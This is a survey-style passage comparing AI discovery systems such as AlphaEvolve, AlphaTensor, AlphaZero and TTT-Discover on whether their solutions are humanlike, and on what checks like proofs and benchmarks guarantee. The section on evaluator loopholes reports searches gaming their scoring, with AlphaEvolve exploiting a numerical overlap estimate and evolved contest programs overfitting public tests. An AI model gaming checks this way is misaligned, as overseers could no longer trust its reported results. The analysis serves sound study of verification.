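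Testing every candidate on real hardware removes the need for a simulator, but it also lets the search exploit any effect in the chip. In Thompson's search, these effects included some that he could not identify and that changed when he moved the circuit.

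## Language-model proposals compared with pure reinforcement learning

The evolved antennas and radio chips look strange, and the searches that produced them used no language model. Many people expect familiar-looking solutions from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, because a model trained on human writing proposes the candidates. If they are right, a search guided by a language model should find more humanlike solutions than one trained by reward alone.

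One reason to expect this is that a language model trained on human code tends to propose familiar structures. Novikov and colleagues write that the model's knowledge of the world replaces the handwritten rules that older evolutionary systems used to change programs. The other reason is that short programs tend to produce regular objects, which would also be true if short Python functions were edited at random instead of by a language model.

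Most comparisons change both what proposes the solutions and how the solutions are represented. For example, Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's data centres over deep reinforcement learning partly because people could interpret and debug it. But deep reinforcement learning would have produced a neural network, whose rule is hidden in its weights, and code is easier to read than weights whether or not a language model wrote it.

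### A readable program with an unreadable output

On matrix multiplication, AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve both end with a table of coefficients, which removes part of this problem. AlphaEvolve doesn't write the table directly. It evolves an optimizer, a program that starts from random coefficients and adjusts them until the rows add up to the right tensor. The researchers supplied a simple optimizer built from standard parts, and AlphaEvolve changed it substantially over 15 rounds of edits. The new version does several things that the original did not:

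- It shrinks the coefficients slightly at every step.
- It adds random noise to them, which fades as the run goes on.
- It penalizes coefficients that are far from a whole number or a half, and the penalty grows during the run.
- It replaces some coefficients with random numbers while computing its penalties, a trick that the code calls "hallucination".

Novikov and colleagues say the changes include several original ideas, but an engineer who trains neural networks would recognize most of them. Comments in the code give reasons for some. According to one comment, the program starts from smaller numbers to encourage schemes with fewer multiplications.

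None of this helps a reader understand the 48-multiplication scheme for 4 × 4 matrices. The optimizer shows how a search can find good coefficients, but not why 48 multiplications are enough. Much of the coefficients' tidiness also comes from people, because the evaluator rounds each one to the nearest whole number or half and the researchers asked for nearly whole numbers in the prompt. The language model therefore made the search program more humanlike, but not the result. A table of coefficients leaves little room for style, so this is a hard case for the claim that language models make solutions more humanlike. Still, it shows that the answer can depend on whether one reads the program or its output.

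AlphaProof also counts against the claim, because its odd Lean proofs show that early training on human code and mathematics doesn't guarantee a human style at the end. Comparing proofs of the same statements from before and after reinforcement learning would help to show whether that stage made the network's proofs less human in style or Lean simply allowed the oddities.

### What AlphaEvolve's ablations measure

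An ablation removes or weakens one part of a system to see how much that part matters. Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on the search for matrix multiplication schemes and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many non-overlapping spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size.

| Ablation | What changes | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | The model always starts from the same initial program | Both |
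| No context | The prompt leaves out information about the problem | Both |
| No evolving instructions | The model no longer suggests improvements to its own prompt | Matrices |
| Loss function only | AlphaEvolve can edit only the part of the optimizer that measures error | Matrices |
| Small model only | One small language model replaces the mixture of models | Matrices |

Averaged over three runs, the full system scored better than every weakened version. The scores measure the quality of the schemes and sphere packings for a given amount of computing, not whether the programs became easier or harder to read.

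Every version also used a language model, so the ablations can't show what would happen without one. The small-model test only substituted a less capable language model. FunSearch's experiment replaced the language model with random edits, but it too compared only scores.

### Measuring readability

Testing the claim properly requires a measure of how readable a program is. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used a formula called Halstead effort. They had AlphaEvolve write Python programs that predict a player's next move in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. One set of programs modelled 411 people, and other sets modelled LLMs playing the same opponents. AlphaEvolve optimised the programs for both accurate predictions and low Halstead effort.

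The formula counts a program's operators, such as + and =, and its operands, such as variables and numbers:

- Volume = (total operators + total operands) × log₂(distinct operators + distinct operands)
- Difficulty = (distinct operators ÷ 2) × (total operands ÷ distinct operands)
- Effort = volume × difficulty

For example, the line y = a + b × a has three operators, all distinct, and four operands, three of them distinct. Its volume is 7 × log₂ 6, or about 18, and its difficulty is 2, so its effort is about 36.

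Many of the evolved programs predicted almost equally well but differed greatly in complexity, so the researchers chose the simplest program whose accuracy score was within 0.005 of the best. The chosen programs were simple enough to compare. The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each of the three moves. The one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also tracks which move the opponent tends to play after each move, which takes nine numbers instead of three. This may explain why Gemini won more often than people did, although the programs are only hypotheses about how each plays.

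AlphaEvolve's most accurate programs predicted human moves about as well as a recurrent neural network, and predicted Gemini's moves better. This is good evidence that readable models need not be less accurate, but weaker evidence that language models naturally write readable code, because the reward favoured simple programs and the prompt asked for descriptive names, one step per line and code that a fellow scientist could understand. Wang and colleagues also trimmed the comments by hand before publishing the programs.

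Halstead effort misses much of what makes code readable. For example, renaming every variable to a meaningless string doesn't change it. A short program can also be hard to interpret, as Herrmann and Pallez found with FunSearch's bin-packing function for the Weibull distribution. AlphaEvolve has a separate language model grade a program's simplicity and adds the grade to the program's scores. But a language model may follow code that people find confusing. Ellenberg's discoveries from reading evolved code suggest a more demanding test, which is whether a reader learns something that leads to a new result.

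### Training the language model during the search

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do not change their language models during a search. Some newer systems train the model during the search by rewarding its attempts at the problem. These systems still write ordinary code, so runs with and without this training can be compared without a change in how solutions are represented.

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source system based on AlphaEvolve that can run with or without training its language model. At each step, the model writes 512 new programs. If training is on, the system then adjusts the model to make high-scoring edits more likely. It gives negative rewards to edits that don't work and to programs that repeat earlier ones.

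One task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a sum of 2.52 with training but only 2.25 without it, even though the run without training had three times as many steps. A model with 8 billion parameters reached about 2.63598 with or without training. Training did more than teach the models to format their edits correctly, since on another problem, rewarding only the format gave worse results than no training.

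Wang, Su and colleagues note that solutions found with and without training "may differ noticeably" even when their scores are close, and that the programs may differ too. They illustrate this with graphs of the solutions but report no measure of readability. Their best circle packing is asymmetric, while AlphaEvolve's is symmetric. Training by reward may not explain this difference, because their packing looks much like one found by ShinkaEvolve, a similar system that doesn't train its models.

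*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, a system that trains an open model with 120 billion parameters on one problem at a time. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the average score, but TTT-Discover gives extra weight to the best attempts because one excellent solution is enough. A typical run has 50 steps of 512 attempts and costs about $500.

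One of its problems, from the mathematician Paul Erdős, involves splitting the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size, A and B. For each integer k, we count the pairs with a in A, b in B and a − b = k. The goal is to make the largest count as small as possible relative to n. For large n, a step function can describe a split by giving the fraction of the numbers in each interval that belong to A.

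| Source | Bound (lower is better) | Pieces in the step function |
|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 51 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 | 95, arranged symmetrically |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 600, arranged asymmetrically |

The system that trains by reward found the longer and less regular object, which is consistent with the claim, but the two systems also differ in their models, prompts and search methods. Without this training, TTT-Discover's model still beat AlphaEvolve, with a bound of 0.380906, by making 25,600 separate attempts. AlphaEvolve, which doesn't train its model by reward, has also used a step function with 50,000 pieces on a related problem, so a long, detailed object is not a sign of reward training.

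The methods in TTT-Discover's code are mostly familiar. For the Erdős problem, it combined gradient descent with random hill climbing and simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts worse solutions to escape dead ends. For an inequality that AlphaEvolve had also worked on, much of the improvement came from linear programming, following ideas in an earlier paper by human researchers.

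Experts who reviewed two of the other solutions did not find them alien either. One was a program for a calculation on graphics processors. It took 1,161 microseconds on one type of processor, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. The competition's organizers called the program's strategy "similar to the current best human solutions", but better executed. The other solution was a method for removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. Eric Sun of MIT called it simple and consistent with the smoothing method it was meant to improve. The two methods are similar partly because the search started from the smoothing method's code.

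These reviews can't show whether training changed the style of the code, because the reviewers knew where the solutions came from and did not compare them with solutions from an untrained version. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran the graphics task without training, but they report only the best program's runtime, which was 2,061 microseconds, compared with 1,203 for the full system on the same test.

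TTT-Discover is also a weak test of how reward changes style, because it trains only a small set of added weights for 50 steps and penalizes the model for drifting from its original behaviour. AlphaProof's network, by contrast, trained on tens of millions of formal statements. ThetaEvolve doesn't penalize drift, so its programs may be better evidence of what reward does on its own.

### Notes instead of training

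*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest controlled comparison so far. It replaces the training in ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover with written notes. The language model stays the same, but it regularly summarizes what has worked and what has failed. Some notes give practical advice on writing valid programs, and others describe strategies that have raised the score. The system then suggests ways to apply these strategies to other programs.

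The versions with notes beat the published scores of the trained versions on all five mathematical problems, though often by tiny margins. The trained versions' scores came from earlier papers, not new runs. The notes cut computing costs by about 83% to 85% where these were measured. Adding training to the notes made the results worse on both problems where this was tested.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often each version built on a program that combined ideas from separate lines of search. On one problem, such programs made up 24.7% of the starting points in the version with notes and 18.6% in the version with training. On another, they made up 10.2% and 8.2%. So the type of learning may affect which ideas a search combines, but these results don't show whether the resulting code is easier to understand. None of the three studies reports readability both with and without training.

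Other recent systems use reward to train only one of their models. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model to suggest high-level changes, while an unchanged model writes the full solution. *HarnessTTT* (2026) trains a model to design the procedure that guides another model's search, and leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged. If reward makes code stranger by changing how a model writes, these systems should keep a more familiar style. Separating the two models may not help if the strangeness comes from the strategies that earn high reward.

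### Code without an explanation

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) object in *ResearchEVO* that readable code is not enough. They say every existing system of this kind, including AlphaEvolve, stops at a program with "no explanation of why the discovered solution works". The achievements they have in mind include AlphaEvolve's improvement on Strassen's algorithm.

This is a largely fair description of what AlphaEvolve outputs. An evolved program may have helpful comments, but the search doesn't have to produce a proof or connect the result to existing theory. The objection is less convincing if it means the results remain unexplained. Deep Think proved the size of a Kakeya set that AlphaEvolve had constructed, and mathematicians explained the hypercubes they found in its code. The objection fits the 48-multiplication scheme better, since that scheme still lacks an explanation.

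A rival system, ResearchEVO, tries to supply the missing explanation. It first evolves a program for performance alone, then has a language model search the literature and write a paper about the program. In one test, it tried to improve error correction in a quantum computer. It adjusted a program that gives each possible error a weight and uses the weights to work out which errors probably occurred. The evolved rule multiplies a weight by 1.5 if the error is near the edge of the device, by 1.2 if it affects the stored information, and by 1.3 if it is isolated. On data from Google's quantum hardware, the rule reduced the rate of uncorrected errors by about 1% on average.

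The rule is easy to read, and the generated paper gives physical reasons for each factor. It might say, for example, that qubits at the edge are noisier. But Zhao and colleagues call this approach "post-hoc rationalization", and a plausible reason found afterwards may not be why the rule works. The generated paper also says the factors came from testing each one at different values, whereas Zhao and colleagues say the evolutionary search found them.

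They also say the search had no access to quantum physics. That is doubtful, because GPT-4o wrote the candidate programs, and its training data almost certainly included work on quantum error correction. If that knowledge influenced the rule, the example supports the idea that language models propose familiar structures, and is weaker evidence that a blind search can find ideas that people later recognize as sensible.

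### The missing experiment

A direct test would change only the proposer and have people judge the results without knowing which proposer produced them. Bin packing would be a good problem for this because the programs are short and it is easy to test whether a reader understands them. For example, the reader could predict whether a program will put an item of size 50 in a bin with 65 units left or in one with 100.

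The researchers could compare four proposers that all write the same kind of Python function:

- a language model that stays unchanged
- the same model, trained by reward during the search
- random edits to the code
- a network trained by reward alone, with no human code in its training data

Researchers would need to compare programs with similar scores, because higher-scoring programs may be stranger regardless of what produced them. This could be difficult, since random edits never matched the language model's best result in FunSearch's experiment. The selection rule should also treat program length the same way for every proposer. Otherwise, a preference for short code could be mistaken for an effect of human training data.

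Comments and variable names would give away which programs came from a language model, so readers should first see versions with the comments removed and the variables renamed. A second group could read the originals, to show how much the names and comments help. Both groups should also read some human-written programs for comparison. Readers should predict what each program does as well as rate how human it looks, because familiar-looking code can still behave in unexpected ways.

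If the stripped programs from all four proposers were equally easy to understand, the choice of Python would probably explain most of the readability that people credit to language models. If the unchanged language model's programs were clearer than those from random edits and from the network trained without human code, the likely reason would be its training on human code. If the same model's programs became less clear after it was trained by reward, that would suggest that reward weakens human habits. The code for ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover is public, so researchers could start by comparing the same model before and after reward training.

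## Search breadth, reward and reasoning as causes of unusual solutions

Searches with and without language models have both produced unusual solutions, so the use of a language model can't be the whole explanation. Three other explanations could apply to either kind of search.

| Explanation | Claim | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | The search tries far more candidates than people can, and some of the good ones are strange | A simpler search of similar size finds similar things |
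| Reward | The search ignores whatever the reward leaves out, including tidiness | A different reward changes the style of the solutions |
| Reasoning | The system has learned concepts that people lack and uses them to choose what to try | Its concepts differ from human ones even when breadth and reward stay the same |

More than one of these causes can apply to the same system. For example, a reward may give thousands of solutions the same top score, and something else then determines which of them the search returns.

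### Adding points at random

AlphaGeometry's language model learned from millions of examples which points to add to a diagram. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried doing without such a model in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. Their simplest program picks a random construction, such as a midpoint or a reflection, and applies it to random parts of the diagram. After adding a few points this way, it runs a symbolic engine like AlphaGeometry's to look for a proof. If the engine fails, the program starts again with different points.

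Adding random points to the diagram, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem, solved 25 of the 30 olympiad problems used to test AlphaGeometry. AlphaGeometry's published score was also 25, but Duan and colleagues count 24 because they found that one step in its proof of a 2020 problem assumes without proof that three points lie on a line.

The full system, HAGeo, looks for points with a special property, such as a place where three or more lines cross or a midpoint that happens to lie on an existing circle. It still chooses among these at random and uses no neural network. HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems. The researchers also collected 409 competition problems that people had rated for difficulty, and gave the random program and HAGeo 2,048 attempts at each.

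| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

These results favour breadth, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the random program and HAGeo use a new symbolic engine. This engine is about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and, unlike AlphaGeometry's, can handle two definitions of the same point. Some of the random program's success may come from the engine. Running random points on AlphaGeometry's engine would separate the effect of breadth from that of the engine.

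Equal scores also don't show that the two systems add the same points, and the best evidence on that question is indirect. HAGeo took less than 20 seconds to solve the 2024 olympiad geometry problem for which AlphaGeometry 2 added the point E. Whichever point HAGeo used, finding a useful point for that problem did not require a trained network.

### Sampling programs without evolution

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) makes a similar comparison for systems that evolve programs. It tests two simple methods. One samples many programs independently from a language model and keeps the best. The other samples a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran without errors, and samples another batch. Neither method uses scores to decide which programs the model sees.

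The researchers ran both methods and ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. Sampling in batches matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and AlphaEvolve's published results on four. Sampling separate programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and AlphaEvolve on two. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, and AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget.

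The simple methods did much worse than AlphaEvolve on one problem, the kissing number in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. A good solution to this problem may require many small improvements to an earlier solution.

Changing what the programs could search over improved the results more than changing the search method. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, every method improved the best earlier bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. This human change improved the bound about 20 times as much as the searches had.

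Hints also helped ShinkaEvolve pack circles. Its standard prompt includes expert advice, such as putting larger circles near the centre. The system reached its best published packing in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three runs with a prompt that gave almost no advice.

This evidence only partly supports breadth as a cause, because the simple methods still sample from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a capable model trained on human writing. Their results show that elaborate selection is often unnecessary, but they don't show that any large search would succeed. FunSearch used a much weaker model and never solved its test problem without evolution.

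### What changes during a run

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) studied the programs that such searches produce along the way. It recorded 121 runs of four open systems with five language models, on six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. Each run had 100 rounds, and the runs produced 10,672 different programs in total.

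The researchers sorted the edits into nine types:

- tuning constants
- refining a small part of the method
- changing the program's overall structure
- combining methods
- making the code more efficient
- fixing a bug
- bringing in an outside library
- removing code
- reorganizing code without changing what it does

A language model labelled every edit, and about two thirds received more than one label. On a sample of 200 edits, its labels exactly matched a person's 74.5% of the time.

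Tuning constants was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to help. Edits that improved efficiency or changed the program's structure had about 1.6 times the odds of raising the score. Edits that brought in a library had 3.6 times the odds, but this figure is shaky because it is based on 104 edits and libraries were the only type on which the model's labels agreed poorly with the person's.

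The searches also explored less than the number of programs suggests. In the median run, about 30% of the lines added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same program's ancestry, typically about five rounds before. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Because programs repeat many stock lines, a line can return without the search revisiting an old idea, but the pattern held for every system and model tested.

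Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much of the progress came from constants alone. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs, kept each one's structure fixed and tuned its constants with Bayesian optimization, which uses the scores so far to choose which values to try next. They allowed only 24 evaluations per program. Tuning improved 22 of the 36, left eight unchanged and made six worse. For 15 programs, they also compared the tuned score with the best score the whole run eventually reached, and tuning matched or beat it in 13 cases. In one, a problem about placing points in a triangle, the run finished at 0.521, while tuning an earlier program reached 0.886.

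Much of the late progress on these mathematical problems therefore required no new idea. This suggests that some of the odd numbers in evolved code, such as the 0.9 and 0.98 in FunSearch's function for admissible sets, may just be values that happened to score well, like those a person might find by trial and error.

The best programs were also similar to the ones people had supplied. The typical best program was six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical problems and four edits away on the contest problems. Most of the other edits did not lead to better programs. In principle, many rounds of selection could produce a program very different from anything in a language model's training data. These runs were too short to show this, but AlphaEvolve's longer runs might.

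Chance also affects what a winning program looks like, so a strange detail in one may be absent from the next. For each of 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score, the researchers gave a model the same prompt ten more times. Nearly all the new programs worked, but almost none had the same text as the original, and the median score was 76% of the original's.

### Rewarding speed on a particular chip

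AlphaTensor provides a cleaner test of reward, because Fawzi and colleagues changed only the reward and kept the rest of the game the same. Normally, AlphaTensor's score depends only on the number of multiplications. In this experiment, the evaluator also timed each correct scheme AlphaTensor found on a real chip and subtracted a multiple of the running time from the score.

Fawzi and colleagues tested AlphaTensor on multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, using an Nvidia V100 graphics processor and a Google TPU v2, a chip designed for neural networks. They divided each matrix into 16 blocks, and AlphaTensor searched for the best 4 × 4 scheme for combining them. They applied the scheme only once and used each chip's standard routines to multiply the blocks.

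On both chips, AlphaTensor found schemes that ran faster than Strassen's scheme applied twice, even though they saved no further multiplications. The gains also held for matrices larger than those used in the search. The new schemes need more additions than Strassen's, but they run faster because the compiler, which translates the scheme into instructions for the chip, can merge these additions efficiently with other operations. A scheme tuned for one chip did not perform as well on the other.

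The reward explanation predicts this result. The plain reward is the same for all of the thousands of known schemes with 49 multiplications, however many additions they use. Adding running time to the reward favoured tables with more non-zero coefficients. A mathematician who saw only such a table might take the extra terms for clumsiness or a deep idea, when they reflect how one compiler groups operations.

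A reward can also leave out part of what people consider the task. In the programming contests that Pelleriti and colleagues used, a program's public score comes from visible tests, but the official ranking uses hidden ones. When they scored the programs on the hidden tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

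### Why pointless steps survive

A reward for correctness alone gives a clean proof and a padded one the same score, and there are far more padded proofs. Suppose a clean proof has ten steps, and any of 20 harmless but unnecessary steps could be added at any of the 11 positions before, between or after them. That proof has 220 padded versions with one extra step, and many more with two or three. A search that stops at the first correct proof will probably return a padded one, unless its proposer is much more likely to generate short proofs.

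Penalizing each step makes unnecessary steps less likely, but a small penalty may not be enough, as AlphaProof's induction on the number 12 showed. The same applies outside mathematics, where some parts of a finished design may be there only because they did no harm, though a person reading it naturally looks for the purpose of every part.

The reward explains how a pointless step can survive, but not why that particular step appeared. A score for correctness does not favour induction on 12 over induction on 7. The choice must come from what the network has learned or from chance.

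### Human concepts in AlphaZero

The reasoning explanation is harder to test because it requires looking inside a network. The best-studied case is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. AlphaTensor builds on AlphaZero and searches in the same way.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the numbers that the network computes internally when assessing a position. For each concept, they tested whether a weighted sum of these numbers could predict it. Many could be predicted this way, including whether a player is in check, can capture the queen or faces checkmate on the next move. The network's relative values for the pieces also ended up close to those that beginners learn.

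So a system trained without human examples had rediscovered much of what people know about chess. But when the researchers searched the network for patterns without specifying human concepts in advance, they could not explain most of the patterns they found in its later layers.

They also compared four training runs that used the same reward and training method but different random starting values. Black has two main replies in the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, and experts consider them about equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply a probability nearly as high. A preference that looks like a distinctive style may therefore be due to chance in one training run.

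### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagree about the best move.
2. For each position, compare the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search chose with sequences it rejected.
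3. Find a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers that is consistently higher along the chosen sequence, or consistently lower, using as few of the numbers as possible. This is a candidate concept.
4. Train an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept, and keep the concept only if that version improves on new examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
5. Keep the concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games describe it better than patterns from human games do. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

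Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts without being told what they were. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
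|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero's plan was to move it further forward first, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then bring it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, which lets White sacrifice the queen a few moves later for a long-term advantage. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but Schut and colleagues consider the way AlphaZero combined them potentially new.

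The paper presents the study as a proof of concept, and the numbers are small. The grandmasters may also have improved because the first puzzles taught them to expect strange moves in general. A second group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped rule this out. However, the scores may understate what the players had learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final round but then chose a different one.

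The study doesn't separate reasoning from the other two causes either. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), suggests that both reward and computing power help explain AlphaZero's style. AlphaZero's training has no penalty for winning slowly, so it sometimes chooses long plans where a person who is ahead would simplify the game to save energy and avoid mistakes. It can also calculate much more than a person, so it can defend complicated positions that people would avoid. The system learned against an opponent as strong as itself, while people often choose moves likely to confuse another person.

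Teaching partly separates the role of ideas from that of computing power. A grandmaster can learn an idea from four puzzles about a concept, but can't gain AlphaZero's computing power from them. If the grandmasters' improvement was real learning, some of AlphaZero's unusual play came from ideas that people had missed but could understand.

### Concepts in AlphaTensor and AlphaDev

Researchers know far less about what AlphaTensor's and AlphaDev's networks have learned. Schut and colleagues' method might work on them, since both systems also search a tree and reject most of its branches. Judging whether a concept was new would be harder, because people have written down relatively few schemes for multiplying small matrices compared with the enormous archive of human chess games.

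There is some indirect evidence that what AlphaTensor's network learns affects which matrix multiplication schemes it finds. Fawzi and colleagues found that training one network on many matrix sizes gave better results than training on each separately, so something it learned from one size was useful for others. They also trained a network on both ordinary arithmetic and arithmetic modulo 2. In ordinary arithmetic, it found a different mix of schemes from a network trained on ordinary arithmetic alone, although the schemes used the same numbers of multiplications. It is unknown whether a mathematician would recognize what the network has learned.

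### Different causes in different systems

Search breadth best explains the small matrix multiplication schemes, since random walks on flip graphs matched or beat many of AlphaTensor's results without any learning. It probably also explains many of AlphaGeometry's added points, at least on easier problems. On harder ones, favoring special points, as HAGeo does, helped much more than making extra attempts. Adding random points solved 13 of the 71 problems rated 4 to 5 with 2,048 attempts and only 18 with 8,192, while HAGeo solved 29 with 2,048.

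Thompson's circuit is clear evidence against search breadth as a general explanation for unusual solutions. His search ran only about 250,000 trials, far fewer than AlphaDev's, and used no neural network that could have learned a concept. The remaining explanations are the reward, which did not depend on how the circuit worked, and the physics of the chip.

The best evidence for unfamiliar concepts comes from chess, though the chess network also contains many familiar ones. AlphaDev's routines for lists of varying length may be another case. AlphaDev-S, which does not learn, did worse on them despite trying far more programs. AlphaDev's network must have learned something that guided it to better programs, unless the difference came from what each system was optimizing. These routines would be a good place to start looking for concepts, because people can read the programs and already understand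 the insertion method behind one of them.

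## Trusting a checked result nobody understands

People can use AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme without knowing why it exists, because anyone can confirm that its 4,096 equations hold. Few results can be checked so completely. A good score on a benchmark or in a simulator leaves much more room for error, and even a formal proof can establish something other than what people wanted.

### What each kind of check guarantees

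| Check | What passing it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic identity | The formula is right for every input | Effects outside the algebra, such as rounding |
| Exhaustive test | The program is right in every listed case | Whether the list covers everything |
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what people meant, and whether the checking program works |
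| Benchmark score | The program did well on the test problems | All other problems |
| Simulation | The design would work if the model were accurate | Whatever the model omits |

The first three checks can rule out exceptions, while the last two only provide evidence. FunSearch's Weibull function packed bins almost perfectly on the kind of problem it was made for and very badly on others. Among the first three checks, a formal proof can cover infinitely many cases, but it relies on a more complicated checking program than the other two do.

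For a routine that sorts three items, testing can amount to proof. If the routine only compares items and moves them, it treats 5, 5, 900 the same way as 1, 1, 2, because every comparison gives the same result. It therefore needs only one test for each way the three items can be ordered, counting ties. Three different numbers can come in six orders. If exactly two are equal, there are six more cases, because any of the three items can be the odd one out, and it can be larger or smaller than the other two. All three can also be equal, so thirteen tests cover every possible input.

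The tests need to include ties. When two numbers are equal, neither is less than the other, so a routine can get a combination of comparison results that never occurs with three different numbers.

The argument also fails if the routine does arithmetic, such as comparing A with B by subtracting B from A and checking the sign. With 32-bit numbers, this routine could pass all 13 tests on small values. But 2 billion minus −2 billion is too large for 32 bits, so the result comes out negative and the routine puts the two numbers in the wrong order. The number of tests needed for exhaustive testing also grows quickly, since five items have 541 orderings with ties and ten have about 102 million.

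Testing can't prove a statement about infinitely many cases. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, which limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. In November 2026 a project used Lean to confirm this for every such zero up to a height of 10⁸. According to the project's announcement, quoted by the Mathstodon social network account theHigherGeometer (2026), the code was 240 million lines long and the computation took more than 240,000 processor-hours. A proof for all the zeros followed a week later and was 17 million lines long.

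Long runs of successful tests have misled mathematicians before. The Mertens conjecture, a stronger claim than the Riemann hypothesis, held for every number anyone had tried, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985.

### Loopholes in the evaluator

AlphaEvolve's evaluators sometimes tested a condition only at sample points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.1)(x − 0.2) passes, because it is zero at two of these points and positive at the rest, but at 0.15 it equals −0.0025. A person who chose a function for other reasons would rarely pick one that is negative only between the test points, but a search will find such functions if negative values improve the score.

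This happened on the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve. The goal was to find a function that overlaps heavily with a copy of itself shifted by any amount within a certain range. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the overlap numerically. Every time, the search eventually found a function so irregular that the estimate was wrong, giving a score above 0.411, which mathematicians had already proved impossible. Without a known limit, a smaller error could have been mistaken for a discovery.

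Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with steps of equal width. This closes the loophole because the overlap then changes linearly between a finite number of positions. Its minimum must fall at one of these positions or at an end of the range, so the evaluator can calculate it exactly.

The researchers restored exactness in other ways on other problems. For one inequality, they had a fast test that used ordinary decimal arithmetic and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. When AlphaEvolve arranged spheres around a central sphere, rounding left tiny overlaps. If these were small enough, a separate mathematical argument showed that an exact arrangement existed.

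Errors can also go undetected when no search is exploiting them, like the gap Duan and colleagues found in one of AlphaGeometry's proofs. AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine both derives the steps and checks them, so a fault in the engine can affect the published score without being caught. A separate checker makes this less likely.

### Proving the wrong statement

Lean is such a checker, but people still have to make sure that it has checked the right thing. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about machine-written Lean code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes them:

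1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the stated theorem?
4. Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful but would reject any attempted proof of it.

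A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. In December 2025, Jason Rute warned in the Lean community's chat about inconsistent assumptions placed before a theorem. If a file begins by assuming that some whole number is smaller than itself, anything follows from that assumption, including the theorem.

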